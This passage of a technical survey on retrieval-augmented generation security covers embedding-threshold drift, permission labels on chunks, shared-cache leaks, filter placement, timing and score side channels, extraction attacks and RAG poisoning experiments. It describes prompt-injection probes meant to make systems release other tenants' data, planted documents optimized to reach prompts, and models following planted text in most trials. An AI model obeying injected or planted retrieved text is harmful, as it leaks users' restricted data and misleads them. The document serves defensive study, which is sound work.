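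Other work also finds that the same cut-off can give different results with different embedding models. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) reports that one small model needed a cut-off of about 0.92 to match the quality another reached at 0.71. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark that matches idioms across languages, scored 18,785 pairs with two models. The two rankings were largely similar (rank correlation 0.784), but the same cut-off kept very different numbers of pairs.

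The shift can also go the other way. In *Why are similarity scores lower with text-embedding-3-small?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, the developer of a tutoring chatbot compared three student questions with a lesson text. The questions scored between 0.77 and 0.79 with text-embedding-ada-002 and between 0.20 and 0.25 with text-embedding-3-small. The chatbot's cut-off of 0.7 would have rejected all three with the new model, so the developer settled on 0.2. Someone else in the thread recommended 0.4 for the newer models, and the blog post *Embeddings similarity threshold* suggests 0.45 in place of 0.85. These are informal tests on a few texts each, but their disagreement suggests that the right value depends on the application as well as the model.

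When a similarity cut-off is used as a relevance test, it affects how much text reaches the language model. If a team has also relied on a high cut-off to keep out loosely related restricted files, those files will get through when a new embedding model produces higher scores. This defence has a serious drawback even if the model never changes. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that high similarity thresholds reduced leakage but also severely reduced usefulness.

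A semantic cache stores earlier answers and reuses one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Suppose a lawyer asks about the price cap in the hosting contract and the cache keeps the answer. Under the old model, the engineer's question about notice periods scores 0.6 against the lawyer's, below the 0.8 cut-off for reuse. Under the new model it scores 0.83, so the engineer receives the lawyer's answer without a search or permission check. These numbers are invented, but Tacheny's results show that a shift of this size is realistic. The underlying fault is that people with different access rights share a cache, which may have been harmless until the scores rose.

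Anomaly detectors have the same weakness. A detector might quarantine any uploaded document whose best match in the collection scores below 0.5, on the theory that planted text looks out of place. In the study of C functions, the E5 model gives most distinct pairs a score near 0.85, so the detector would rarely trigger after a move to that model. After a move to a model with lower scores, the detector would quarantine many ordinary documents, and staff might then switch it off.

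Tacheny proposes a correction that leaves the vectors alone. For each model, it fits an increasing function from the raw score s to the human scale. The simplest one tested is

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where a and b come from sentence pairs that people have rated. After this step, a cut-off of 0.8 selected pairs of similar quality with all six models: between 79 and 86 percent of accepted pairs also had a human rating of at least 0.8. The scale belongs to the ratings used to fit it, however, and these were ratings of sentence pairs, not of questions against chunks. A team would want to fit the function on its own data.

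Recalibration can't restore every old decision, because models also rank pairs differently by similarity. When Tacheny compared one pair with another, two models ordered them oppositely in 8.0 to 14.8 percent of cases, depending on the models. However carefully the team resets the cut-off, some questions that never shared a cached answer before will share one after the change.

### Chunks that cross a permission boundary

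In the best documented chunking failure, a team introduces chunking without copying permissions to the chunks, and can end up with labels on the documents but none on the chunks the search returns. According to Microsoft, the Azure indexer for SharePoint stores permissions as metadata for each indexed document, and a team that splits documents must also map the permission fields to every chunk.

The remaining problems arise when parts of a single document, or of a file assembled from several, have different readers. For example, a supplier handbook might have a main text that all staff may read and an annex on negotiating tactics that is only for the legal department. If the old program cut the text at headings, no chunk contained text from both parts. A new program that cuts every 400 words will sooner or later put the end of the main text and the start of the annex in the same chunk. That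 chunk has only one label, and if the label comes from the text at the start of the chunk, all staff can read the opening of the annex.

Overlap makes this more common. Many programs repeat the last part of each chunk at the start of the next one, so that a sentence near a cut keeps some context. If a chunk has c words and each chunk starts s words after the one before, then a boundary at a random position falls inside about (c − 1)/s chunks on average. For 400-word chunks and a collection with 5,000 such boundaries, this gives:

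| Overlap | Mixed chunks per boundary | Mixed chunks in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | about 5,000 |
| 80 words | 1.25 | about 6,200 |
| 200 words | 2.0 | about 10,000 |

Cutting at headings prevents this only if the overlap also stops at headings. Otherwise, a program that starts a new chunk at the heading after the annex still copies the annex's last 80 words into it. The calculation assumes that cuts ignore boundaries, and it doesn't measure how sensitive the copied words are. A safe rule is to restrict a mixed chunk to readers who are allowed to see all its parts, as Liu proposed for stored summaries. Engineers then lose access to some handbook text they are entitled to read, but smaller chunks or cuts at permission boundaries reduce that loss.

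Some pipelines search small chunks and then give the language model more text than the search matched. Parent-document retrieval replaces each matching chunk with the whole document or section it came from, and window expansion adds the neighbouring chunks. Both steps usually happen after the filter. If the search returns six chunks and window expansion adds one neighbour on each side, up to 18 chunks reach the prompt, only six of which the filter has checked. When the engineer's question matches the last paragraph of the handbook's main text, window expansion fetches the beginning of the legal annex.

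The expansion step typically fetches text by its identifier, a kind of fetch that has exposed restricted documents in a demonstration. In *Day 15｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰*, 大魔術熊貓工程師 (2026) built a small retrieval program with fictional documents from two companies. An employee of one company could read the other's internal purchasing rules by supplying their document number, because the lookup function didn't compare the document's owner with the user's company. The program ran on a local machine rather than a live search service, so it shows that the fault is possible and easy to make, but not that any product has it. Whether window expansion leaks in a given pipeline depends on whether its lookup omits the same check.

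Generated text can mix restricted and open content in a subtler way. To improve search, some pipelines have a language model write a summary of each document, or a sentence that places a chunk in context, and store that text at the top of the chunk. For the handbook's paragraph on notice periods, the model might write, "This paragraph sets out notice periods, which the company is willing to waive for a 5 percent discount." The discount comes from the legal annex, but the chunk has the staff handbook's label, so even a filter that checks labels perfectly will deliver the sentence to everyone.

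Summaries aren't reliably safer than the text they condense. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested summarization as a defence. It reduced leakage when attackers tried to extract any information they could, but sometimes increased leakage when they sought particular information, because summaries tend to keep and emphasize sensitive details. The experiments did not test headers with the wrong label. The natural remedy for headers is to generate each one only from text that all of the chunk's readers may see.

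Late chunking mixes the vectors and leaves the text alone. Ordinarily, a program cuts the document first and the embedding model sees one chunk at a time. With late chunking, the model reads the whole document (or as much as it can take in) and produces a vector hᵢ for each token, meaning each word or part of a word. The program then averages the token vectors within each chunk's limits:

v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

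Here n is the number of tokens in the chunk. Each hᵢ already reflects the words around it, including words outside the chunk. The technique does this so that a paragraph that says only "the supplier" can match a search for the supplier's name.

Late chunking also lets restricted text affect the vector of a permitted chunk. Suppose the restricted legal annex discusses a plan to replace the hosting supplier with a company called Northwind, which the main text never mentions. An engineer who searches for "Northwind" may find a paragraph on notice periods at the top of the results. The engineer receives no forbidden words, so the leakage rate stays at zero, but the search no longer satisfies non-interference because editing the annex changes what the engineer sees. The strength of the effect depends on the model and the length of the document. Some influence follows from the design, but establishing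 a usable leak would require an experiment. Running late chunking separately on each part of a document that has its own readers removes the problem.

### Settings that open another route

Increasing k does not weaken access control if the labels and filters are correct, but it can expose existing faults. For example, the unlabelled contract clause ranked fourteenth enters the prompt at k = 20. Window expansion multiplies the exposure because each extra result also adds its neighbouring chunks. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that larger retrieval windows let an attacker extract more information with each query. That finding concerns extraction in general, not broken permission filters, but it is consistent with this risk.

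Hybrid retrieval adds a second search, often with its own index and query syntax. A team that adds keyword search to an existing vector search has to write the permission condition for the keyword search too. If it forgets, merging the two result lists won't remove forbidden text, because the merging formula uses only ranks. Suppose the formula adds 1/(60 + rank) for each list. A legal clause that the user isn't allowed to see, but that comes first in the unfiltered keyword list, scores 1/61, or 0.0164. It ranks above a permitted handbook paragraph that comes second in the vector list and doesn't appear in the keyword list, which scores 1/62, or 0.0161.

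Eric's tutorial shows how forbidden text can rank first when a filter is missing. Its test collection held a refund policy from the user's own company and one from another company, whose wording was closer to the question. Without a filter, the search ranked the other company's policy first, with a similarity of 0.805 against 0.716 for the right one. With a filter, it returned the right policy. Eric wrote the documents to produce this contrast, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it would happen. The example concerns a vector filter, so applying it to a missing keyword filter is an inference, though a small one.

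Graph expansion needs a permission check at every step. A graph-based system records links between people, companies and documents, then follows them from the chunks that matched. The engineer's question leads to a handbook paragraph, which links to the hosting supplier, which links to the supplier's contract. A permission check on the handbook paragraph doesn't establish whether the engineer may read the contract. The survey by Xu and colleagues includes a defence called Retrieval Pivot, which checks authorization at each of these hops.

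Hop-by-hop checks still depend on the labels. Liu and colleagues report that defences for hybrid graph retrieval remained vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of the documents' metadata labels were randomly corrupted. A graph's links can also hold sensitive facts, and a link such as "negotiating with" can reveal as much as a memo. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that graph-based systems leaked less raw text but were more vulnerable to extraction of entities and relationships. Labelling only the documents would leave those links unprotected.

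Query rewriting uses a language model to turn a user's message into a better search. It does not weaken access control as long as it changes only the search terms. If it also fills in search conditions, such as a date range or a department, the user's words can influence the filter. In the tutorial by 大魔術熊貓工程師, the application took the scope "all companies" from the user's request and passed it to the search, which returned another company's document. In the repaired version, the server derives the company from the user's identity, and the program fixes which field and which comparison the filter uses, so nothing in the request can widen it.

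The same tutorial shows how a cache can leak data when it doesn't distinguish between users. One user searched for a confidential purchasing policy, and the program stored the results under the text of the query. When a user from a different company typed the same query, the program returned the stored results without running a new search, so the correct search filter was never applied. This can also happen without malice. If two employees ask, "What is my notice period?", the second receives the answer meant for the first.

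A stricter similarity cut-off can't fix this. *Safety as Computation* (2026) proves that, for any cut-off below 1, there are cases where a shared semantic cache gives one customer an answer derived from data that the customer isn't allowed to access. The example in the proof is mild. Both customers' answers are the same line about an account balance, so the recipient learns something only in a formal sense. But the problem is general, because two texts can be arbitrarily similar even when different people are allowed to read their sources.

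The repaired tutorial program keys each stored result by company, user and query. It treats the result as a list of document numbers and checks the user's right to each document again before using it. This recheck matters because the key still matches after a permission changes. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) notes that keeping a separate cache for each user stops reuse across users but lowers the share of questions the cache can answer, so the system calls the language model more often and responds more slowly. The extra calls cost money, which gives a team trying to cut its bill a reason to share the cache more widely.

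Combining approximate search with filters can lose permitted results without leaking forbidden ones. In the older of its two modes, Amazon's S3 Vectors applies filters during the search, and AWS's *Metadata filtering* warns that this may return fewer than k results when very few vectors match the filter. Teams can switch an index to the newer mode, and a rebuild may also change the mode, so the same filter can return different results after a migration.

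Missing results still create a security risk indirectly. A contractor with access to forty documents gets empty answers and complains, so an engineer looks for a quick fix. Making the search more thorough is slower but leaves the filter in place. Switching to post-filtering with a large k also returns results, but it gives up the protection of filtering first.

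## Measured leakage under different filters and retrieval settings

Without a permission filter, a shared search returns forbidden text for between half and nearly all test questions, depending on what they ask. In experiments by three research teams, a working filter reduced the leakage rate to zero. Filters still differ in how much permitted text they fail to return, and a patient user can sometimes infer or extract a good deal of information even when the leakage rate is zero.

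### Leakage with and without a filter

Arceo and Narsing set up a document store for three fictional tenants, meaning customers or departments that share one system. The finance, engineering and legal tenants each had 100 documents of about 512 tokens, and their topics partly overlapped. They ran 300 probes in which a user from one tenant searched for another tenant's documents. Without a filter, 98 to 100 percent of the probes returned at least one forbidden chunk, compared with none when a filter was used.

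In a separate experiment, the same researchers used artificial vectors in place of real embeddings, built so that documents from different tenants had a similarity of about 0.95. This time the unfiltered search leaked on only 52 percent of queries. They don't explain the difference, but their other results suggest a reason:

| Search | Relevant chunks found | Results that were relevant | Mean reciprocal rank |
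|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 20.0% | 0.700 |
| Filter on each chunk | 100% | 43.3% | 1.000 |
| Separate index for each tenant | 100% | 20.0% | 1.000 |

Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so 1.000 means that a relevant chunk always came first. Since the filtered search still found every relevant chunk, the user must have been allowed to read them all. The queries therefore seem to have been ordinary questions about the user's own documents, where forbidden chunks appeared only as close neighbours. The 300 probes were direct requests for forbidden text, so the best match was nearly always forbidden.

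A leakage rate depends on the test questions as well as the system, so a team can't compare its rate with a published one, or compare a baseline with a candidate tested on different questions.

The table also shows that the filter more than doubled the share of results that were relevant. This improvement is misleading because the filter only shortened the lists and found no additional relevant chunks. The separate indexes filled all five places with permitted chunks, and 20 percent of their results were relevant, the same share as in the unfiltered search.

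Arceo and Narsing also ran 90 probes containing instructions meant to trick the system into releasing other tenants' data. The unfiltered search leaked on 80 percent of these probes in one configuration and 62 percent in another. The filter blocked all 90 because it does not depend on the wording of the question. It worked equally well whether the user's application or the server controlled the search. However, a compromised application could call the unfiltered search, so the filter is safe against a hostile user only when the server controls the search.

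Liu found a similar contrast in assistants with long-term memory. With no permission check, forbidden items entered 82 percent of 100,000 prompts, with an average of 2.7 per affected prompt. When the check ran before ranking, none entered any of 200,000 prompts. The check also raised the share of relevant permitted items in the top five by about 30 percentage points, because forbidden items no longer took up places.

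For post-filtering, the measured leakage rate depends on whether the tester counts unauthorized text before or after the filter. Liu and colleagues cite work by Namboothiri in which fetching first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorized text in 86.1 percent of queries. Arceo and Narsing measured zero leakage for a post-filter. Both results can be right if Namboothiri counted the unauthorized text that the search fetched, and Arceo and Narsing counted only what remained after the filter.

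*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared filtering in application code with filtering inside the database. The store held 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. The application filter leaked on two of 1,000 queries (0.2 percent), and the database filter leaked on none.

The researchers simulated the bugs that caused the two leaks, so the 0.2 percent reflects how often they made the filter fail, not how often real filters fail. They ran both designs in PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, and didn't test a separate vector database.

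Liu and colleagues cite this result as evidence for row-level security, which lets an administrator attach an access rule to a table so that the database applies it to every query. But the query Budigi and Sirigiri published has the tenant condition written into it, so a programmer could leave it out, a mistake that row-level security would protect against.

Their design has another security benefit because it keeps vectors and permissions in one database, where a single transaction can update both. In the two-part design, the parts were out of sync for an average of 3.54 milliseconds after each update. That is much shorter than the wait for a scheduled permission sync, but both parts were on one system that was working normally.

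### What post-filtering costs in recall

Arceo and Narsing saw recall fall sharply with post-filtering on a database that couldn't apply the filter during the search. The table gives their results at each collection size. Recall@5 is recall within the top five results after filtering. Leakage was zero at every size.

| Chunks in the collection | Recall@5 | Extra time for the filter |
|---|---|---|
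| 100 | 1.000 | 0.74 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.79 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.00 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 2.95 ms |

The recall figures equal 100 divided by the number of chunks at every size. This pattern probably reflects how the researchers built the test, because it would be expected if relevant chunks were ranked at random. In a real collection, relevant chunks tend to rank near the top, so recall should fall more slowly, and the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figures.

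Liu's experiment shows that post-filtering can avoid this loss. A post-filter that examined the 20 highest-ranked items found exactly as much permitted evidence as a filter applied before ranking, because each test had only eight distracting items, too few to fill the 20 places. Post-filtering works well as long as the system fetches more chunks than the number of forbidden ones likely to outrank the right answer. That number grows as other departments add documents.

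This loss gives engineers a reason to weaken the filter. If a team's quality report shows recall of 0.002 after a migration, the quickest way to raise it is to remove the filter. The reported leakage rate will still be zero if the tests run under an account with access to everything. Less drastic changes have similar effects. An engineer might run a second, unfiltered search whenever the first returns nothing, or add the complaining users to a group with broader access. Each change looks like a fix for search quality. This is a prediction based on incentives, as none of these studies observed engineers making such changes.

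The filter adds too little delay to justify dropping it. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, the complete permission check, including the login server, added about 19 milliseconds to a request in which the language model took three to seven seconds. They recommend databases that apply the filter during the vector search, and report that these keep Recall@5 at 1.000 at every size. But their table gives measurements only for the database that can't filter during the search.

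### Indexes built around permissions

Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how much harder a search has to work when an index contains forbidden vectors. They define an inflation factor for each role, meaning a group of users with the same access rights:

λ = (vectors in the index) / (vectors in the index that the role may read), rounded up

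A graph search normally keeps a list of about five to ten times as many candidates as the results it needs. To preserve recall when the user may read only part of the index, it has to multiply the length of that list by λ, the total number of chunks divided by the number the user may read. For ten results, it might keep 50 candidates if the user may read everything. If the user may read 1 percent, λ is 100 and the list grows to 5,000. For a contractor who may read 40 of 50,000 chunks, λ is 1,250 and the list would need 62,500 candidates, more than the whole index contains. It would then be simpler to compare the question with every vector.

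A search that doesn't fetch more candidates after filtering may return too few results. Suppose it keeps 40 candidates and the user's tenant owns 5 percent of the collection. If the tenant's chunks are spread evenly, an average of two candidates will pass the filter when the application requested five.

In Budigi and Sirigiri's measurements, a search took 0.91 milliseconds with no conditions and 0.25 milliseconds with conditions on tenant, date, category and user. They attribute this kind of speed-up to the conditions narrowing the search, which is plausible. But a search that stopped early and returned a short list would also be fast, and they don't report recall or the number of rows returned, which any benchmark of filtered search should include.

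The opposite extreme is a separate index for each role. Every search then covers only permitted vectors, but the system must store a shared document once for every role that may read it. In Han and colleagues' small example with three roles, this takes 1.5 times the storage of a single index. The extra storage grows when many roles share documents or when users hold several roles.

Han and colleagues propose a compromise called VEDA. It first puts vectors with exactly the same set of permitted roles into the same block. It then copies some blocks to where they save the most search time and merges others, within a storage limit set by the operator. VEDA builds a graph index for large groups and searches small ones by comparing the query with every vector. For each query, it starts with the groups that contain only permitted vectors. It searches a mixed group more thoroughly only if that group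 might improve on the results found so far.

On three datasets, VEDA was 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, an earlier method that builds extra indexes for common filters, and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee, which divides the data by role. These figures measure speed, not leakage. The mixed groups still contain forbidden vectors, so their results need a permission check. In the same study, a single index with post-filtering was more efficient for users who are allowed to read most of the collection, which is also when post-filtering loses little recall.

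The blocks depend on who may read each document, not on its vector. A new embedding model would therefore leave the blocks unchanged, although the system would have to rebuild every graph. A company reorganization would change the blocks.

### What timing and scores reveal about hidden text

A post-filter can disclose a forbidden record's contents even if it never returns the record. Espiritu and Cash showed this in PostgreSQL and in two widely used text search systems, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch. In each case, they logged in as an ordinary user, and the filter worked as designed.

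For PostgreSQL, the researchers created a hospital database with one million fictional patients at 10,000 clinics. A doctor could see only one clinic's patients. When a query matched hidden records, the database took slightly longer to answer because it had to check permissions on each match. The researchers timed about 40 million queries over two and a half hours and used the timings to recover 99.99 percent of the patients' Social Security numbers. In a further test, they correctly reassembled all 100,000 patient records they tried to recover, each with an identity number, postcode and age.

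Elasticsearch and OpenSearch leaked information through relevance scores, which depended partly on hidden documents. The researchers recovered every indexed word and every phrase of up to four words from a hidden collection of up to 1,000 real company emails. This took about four minutes for ten emails and six hours for 1,000. For a set of ten emails, they also joined the phrases into long readable passages that preserved the general meaning.

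These were laboratory tests under conditions that favoured the attacker. The patient database fitted in memory, and nobody edited the emails during the experiment. The user could send almost any query, see exact scores and, in the text search systems, add documents. One common way of writing the PostgreSQL access rule made the timing much noisier, so that a single measurement was right only 73 percent of the time.

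Espiritu and Cash blocked the PostgreSQL leak by organizing the index by clinic and rewriting the access rule so that the database could use that index. After both changes, their test did no better than guessing. Either change alone left the leak fully open. For text search, they recommend calculating scores only from documents the user may see. They notified the makers of all three products in January 2026. Elastic rated the problem a low priority, and the other two acknowledged the report.

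The tests didn't include vector search, so applying these results to RAG requires some inference. The scoring leak should carry over most directly to hybrid retrieval, since its keyword half usually relies on the same BM25 statistics. Cosine similarity doesn't have this problem, so a team that adds keyword search to a vector-only pipeline may introduce the leak, particularly if the application shows scores to users.

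The timing leak is less likely to carry over. In PostgreSQL, the number of permission checks depended on how many hidden records matched. A post-filter on a fixed top-k list checks k results whatever the hidden chunks contain. But some systems keep fetching until they have enough permitted results, and these will take longer when many hidden chunks rank near the top. A team that fixes short result lists by fetching more results may therefore create a timing signal.

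A language model between the user and the database also makes the attack much slower. If each answer took three seconds, asking 40 million questions one after another would take almost four years. Espiritu and Cash note that recovering a single chosen record takes far fewer queries, and they don't settle whether their methods work through an application with a narrow interface. A search endpoint that returns chunks and scores directly would be much closer to their test conditions.

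### How much one account can extract

A permission filter limits which chunks an account can reach, but not how many of those chunks the account can copy. A subscriber to a medical database could try to download the whole collection through the chat window, as could someone who has stolen an employee's password. Only 16 of the 118 studies in Liu and colleagues' survey model an authorized user.

In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six published extraction methods, with 200 queries each, against RAG pipelines built on scientific papers, medical texts, financial questions and company emails. They counted a chunk as leaked if the answer reproduced more than half of its words in order. They divided the number of different leaked chunks by the maximum number of chunks that 200 queries could return.

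Two things had to happen for text to leak. The queries had to retrieve chunks the attacker hadn't already seen, and the language model had to copy them into its answer. The leakage was close to the product of the two rates. The figures below are for one extraction method on the company emails:

| Language model | Different chunks retrieved, as share of maximum | Queries that led to copying | Product | Measured leakage |
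|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 88.4% | 100% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 99.0% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 81.2% | 58.5% | 47.5% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 6.8% |

Retrieval was fairly similar in all four rows, so the language model accounts for most of the difference. Models that scored higher on an instruction-following test also tended to leak more (correlation 0.578). A team that upgrades its language model could therefore increase extraction without changing retrieval.

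The leakage percentages are shares of the maximum number of chunks the attacker could retrieve. The pipeline returned five chunks per query, so 200 queries could retrieve at most 1,000. Leakage of 88.3 percent therefore means about 883 emails, or 0.15 percent of a collection of 577,401. Small collections are much more exposed. In a longer test of the same method, the attacker covered 30.4 percent of a collection after 500 queries, 62.7 percent after 2,000 and 83.7 percent after 6,000. Later queries retrieved fewer new chunks because more of the results were repeats.

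Zhang and colleagues also added three components to the pipeline one after another, using six language models:

- A reranker made almost no difference. Its small correlations with retrieval and leakage could easily be due to chance.
- A query rewriter increased the variety of chunks retrieved. It helped the weakest extraction methods most, so an attacker needed less skill.
- A summarizer, which condenses the chunks before the language model sees them, greatly reduced leakage. It also made answers less faithful to their sources.

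Zhang and colleagues' measure may overstate how much summarizing reduces leakage, because an answer can reveal a fact without repeating half the words of a chunk. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source, and it eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens or more. An attacker who could ask three questions, using earlier replies to choose the next one, still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts with one language model (margin of error 36.7 to 60.8 percent) and 31.7 percent with another. Zhang and colleagues' measure would miss many facts disclosed in this way.

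The researchers also compared two ways of selecting chunks. Taking the nearest chunks leaked slightly more than a method that trades some similarity for variety. This is surprising because a more varied selection should expose more distinct chunks. The researchers suggest that the nearest chunks repeat one another, exposing the same sensitive text several times, but they didn't test this explanation. They used one embedding model throughout and treated each document as a single chunk, so their results can't show how re-embedding or re-chunking affects extraction.

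*Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives more direct evidence on retrieval depth. Its experiments varied the number of entities and relationships retrieved per query from 5 to 15, using 5,000 documents each from a medical and an email collection. The share of retrieved items that appeared in the answer was lowest at 5, then rose and levelled off, often above 70 percent, at 10 and 15. Even when the share is constant, more text leaks as depth increases, since 70 percent is 7 items at a depth of 10 but between 10 and 11 at a depth of 15. Even at 5, attackers obtained 86 of the specific items they were looking for.

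Leakage also increased with the number of queries. In the medical collection, the share of all entities that leaked rose from about 5 percent after 50 queries to over 27 percent after 250. These experiments used one language model and one embedding model, so the exact shares may differ with other models.

If each query returns k chunks, an account limited to 200 queries a day can retrieve at most 1,000 chunks at k = 5 and 4,000 at k = 20. Raising k to improve answers therefore weakens an existing query limit by the same factor. Operators can avoid this by capping the number of different chunks an account receives each day, which also restricts attackers who use fewer, broader queries.

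## Poisoning experiments that vary the retriever and retrieval depth

A permission filter can't stop a planted document that everyone is allowed to read. The document reaches the language model if the search ranks it high enough, which depends on settings that a migration changes. Retrieving more chunks lets poisoned text into the top-k for more questions. Adding keyword search blocked all 50 attacks in one experiment but made attacks easier in another. The results differed because the attackers planted different kinds of text.

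### Comparing 432 configurations

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison. They took 100 pairs of similar questions from the public datasets HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and MS MARCO, which has general questions about web passages. For each question, a language model wrote a false passage in the style of an encyclopedia. The passage opened with the question and a wrong answer, then repeated the question's key terms.

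The researchers tested three retrievers: BM25, vector search with a BGE embedding model, and a graph-based retriever that follows links between related documents. They ran each retriever with every combination of two datasets, three retrieval depths, three arrangements of clean and poisoned databases, two chunk sizes, two overlaps and two language models, for a total of 432 configurations.

They then fitted a linear regression to each measure. A coefficient gives the average change when one factor moves away from its reference value and the others stay the same. The reference values included BM25, HotpotQA and k = 2. The table shows the five largest effects on exposure and on the attack success rate, in percentage points:

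| Change | Exposure | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 to vector search | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| BM25 to graph-based retrieval | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| HotpotQA to MS MARCO | −10.3 | – |
| k = 2 to k = 3 | +4.2 | – |
| k = 2 to k = 5 | +9.2 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout to gpt-oss-120b | – | +16.9 |
| One database to two | – | −4.4 |
| One poisoned database to two | – | +6.2 |

Vector search reduced attack success by more than it reduced exposure. It also raised the share of correct answers by 9.8 points, so it probably helped both by finding better clean evidence and by keeping planted passages out. With graph-based retrieval, the share of questions the language model declined to answer rose by 7.8 points, which accounts for part of the drop in attack success.

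These averages combine datasets with very different results. The strongest interaction for attack success was between dataset and retriever, with an average coefficient of 0.155, followed by the three-way interaction between dataset, retriever and depth, at 0.134. Graph-based retrieval reduced exposure most on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, exposure was high with all three retrievers and close to its maximum at larger k. A deeper search can hardly raise exposure that is already near 100 percent, so the average of 9.2 points probably understates the effect of depth on collections that start lower. A team can't use these coefficients to predict results on its own documents.

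The experiment also used only one kind of attack, which put the question's words into every planted passage. That favours the attacker when the retriever is BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the question. Pereira and colleagues didn't test hybrid retrieval or a reranker. They found that chunk size made little difference.

### More results bring in more poison and more clean text

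If the ranking stays the same, exposure can't fall as k grows, because the top five results include the top two. How fast it rises depends on the attack. A follow-up paper, *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026), spread each false claim over five documents that looked mostly harmless individually. It tested 108 configurations, leaving out the chunking variations.

When the attack depended on several weak hints reaching the language model together, raising k from 2 to 5 increased exposure by 14.1 points and attack success by 7.6 points. The same change had increased exposure by 9.2 points for the single false passage. A larger k leaves room for more of the hints. The advantage of graph-based retrieval over BM25 shrank from 17.0 points of exposure to 6.8, and vector search no longer had one of the five largest effects on exposure. On MS MARCO with k = 5, the attack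 success rate for vector search was 14.2 points higher than the factors and their smaller combinations would predict. A team that chose vector search because it resisted the first attack could therefore lose some of that resistance by raising k.

Attack success doesn't always rise with exposure, because a deeper search also retrieves more clean text. In *RefineRAG* (2026), which refines planted text word by word, attack success peaked at k = 5 and declined towards k = 10.

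Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this more broadly, with 13 attacks on five question-answering datasets. They also made medium and large expansions of each dataset by adding passages that contain the correct answers. On the original version of Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, most attacks worked about equally well at every retrieval depth (k) because the collection held few correct passages and the extra results were mostly irrelevant. On the expanded versions, a larger k retrieved more poisoned text but also more correct passages, so most attacks did not become more successful. On the medium expansion, two attacks designed to get the most out of each planted text did become more successful as k grew.

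Attacks succeeded less often when the corpus contained more correct text. With k = 5, a simple attack that plants an instruction to give the wrong answer succeeded for 94 percent of questions on the original NQ, 18 percent on the medium expansion and 8 percent on the large one. Company documents may often resemble the original NQ. If only one handbook paragraph states a supplier's notice period, retrieving 20 chunks can't bring in a second paragraph to confirm it.

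### Hybrid retrieval as a defence

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested whether adding keyword search to vector search keeps planted text out of the results. The collection held 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. Each attack used two documents that both had to appear in the top five results. A program replaced words in them step by step to bring their vectors closer to that of a target question.

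With vector search alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks (38 percent), and at least one did in 72 percent. Thornton then ranked documents by a combined score:

score = α v + (1 − α) b

Here v is the vector score and b is the BM25 score, each rescaled from 0 to 1 for each question. With α at 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, none of the 50 pairs had both documents in the top five. Zero out of 50 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. Exposure may also have been above zero, because one document of a pair could have appeared without the other. Thornton reports exposure only for vector search.

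A made-up example with α = 0.5 shows how the combined score works:

| Document | v | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text optimized for vector search | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary relevant post | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Planted text that repeats the question | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.975 |

The first document ranks highest on vector similarity, but it shares few words with the question, so the ordinary post ranks above it when keyword search is included. Keyword search does not protect against the last document, which scores highly on both measures.

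An attacker who knows about the keyword search can try to raise both scores. Simply adding keywords to the planted documents failed in all 25 variations that Thornton tried. Rebuilding the documents to raise both scores worked every time, and the rebuilt documents contained all of the question's keywords.

| Attack and search method | Both documents retrieved | Both retrieved, and seldom for harmless questions |
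|---|---|---|
| Optimized for vectors, vector search | 38% | 6% |
| Optimized for vectors, hybrid retrieval | 0% | 0% |
| Optimized for both, hybrid retrieval | 100% | 20–44% |

The results provide little evidence that hybrid retrieval stops an attacker who prepares for it. Thornton concludes that it still makes attacks considerably harder, but does so by comparing the 38 percent with the 20 to 44 percent, and these figures measure different things. In either column of the table, the adapted attack did better against hybrid retrieval than the original attack did against vector search. That doesn't show that hybrid retrieval is weaker, because the adapted attacks ran on a sample of only 2,000 posts, where planted text had much less competition.

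Thornton recommends setting α to 0.5 or less. But all three values blocked the original attack, and the adapted attack succeeded most often at α = 0.3 (11 of 25 attacks) and least often at α = 0.7 (5 of 25). With so few attacks, the difference could be due to chance, but the results don't support preferring a heavier keyword weight.

In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 attacks, with or without keyword search, so hybrid retrieval didn't help. The planted documents were about computer security, and an encyclopedia has few other articles on that subject that could outrank them. Thornton counts this as zero successful attacks because the documents also appeared for at least 92 percent of harmless questions, which would make them easy to notice, but for an operator measuring exposure, it is the worst result in the study.

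Keeping planted text out of the prompt matters because language models don't reliably resist it. When Thornton put the planted pairs into the prompts of five models, the success rate across 15 attacks ranged from 46.7 percent (GPT-5.3) to 93.3 percent (Llama 4).

### Text that repeats the question

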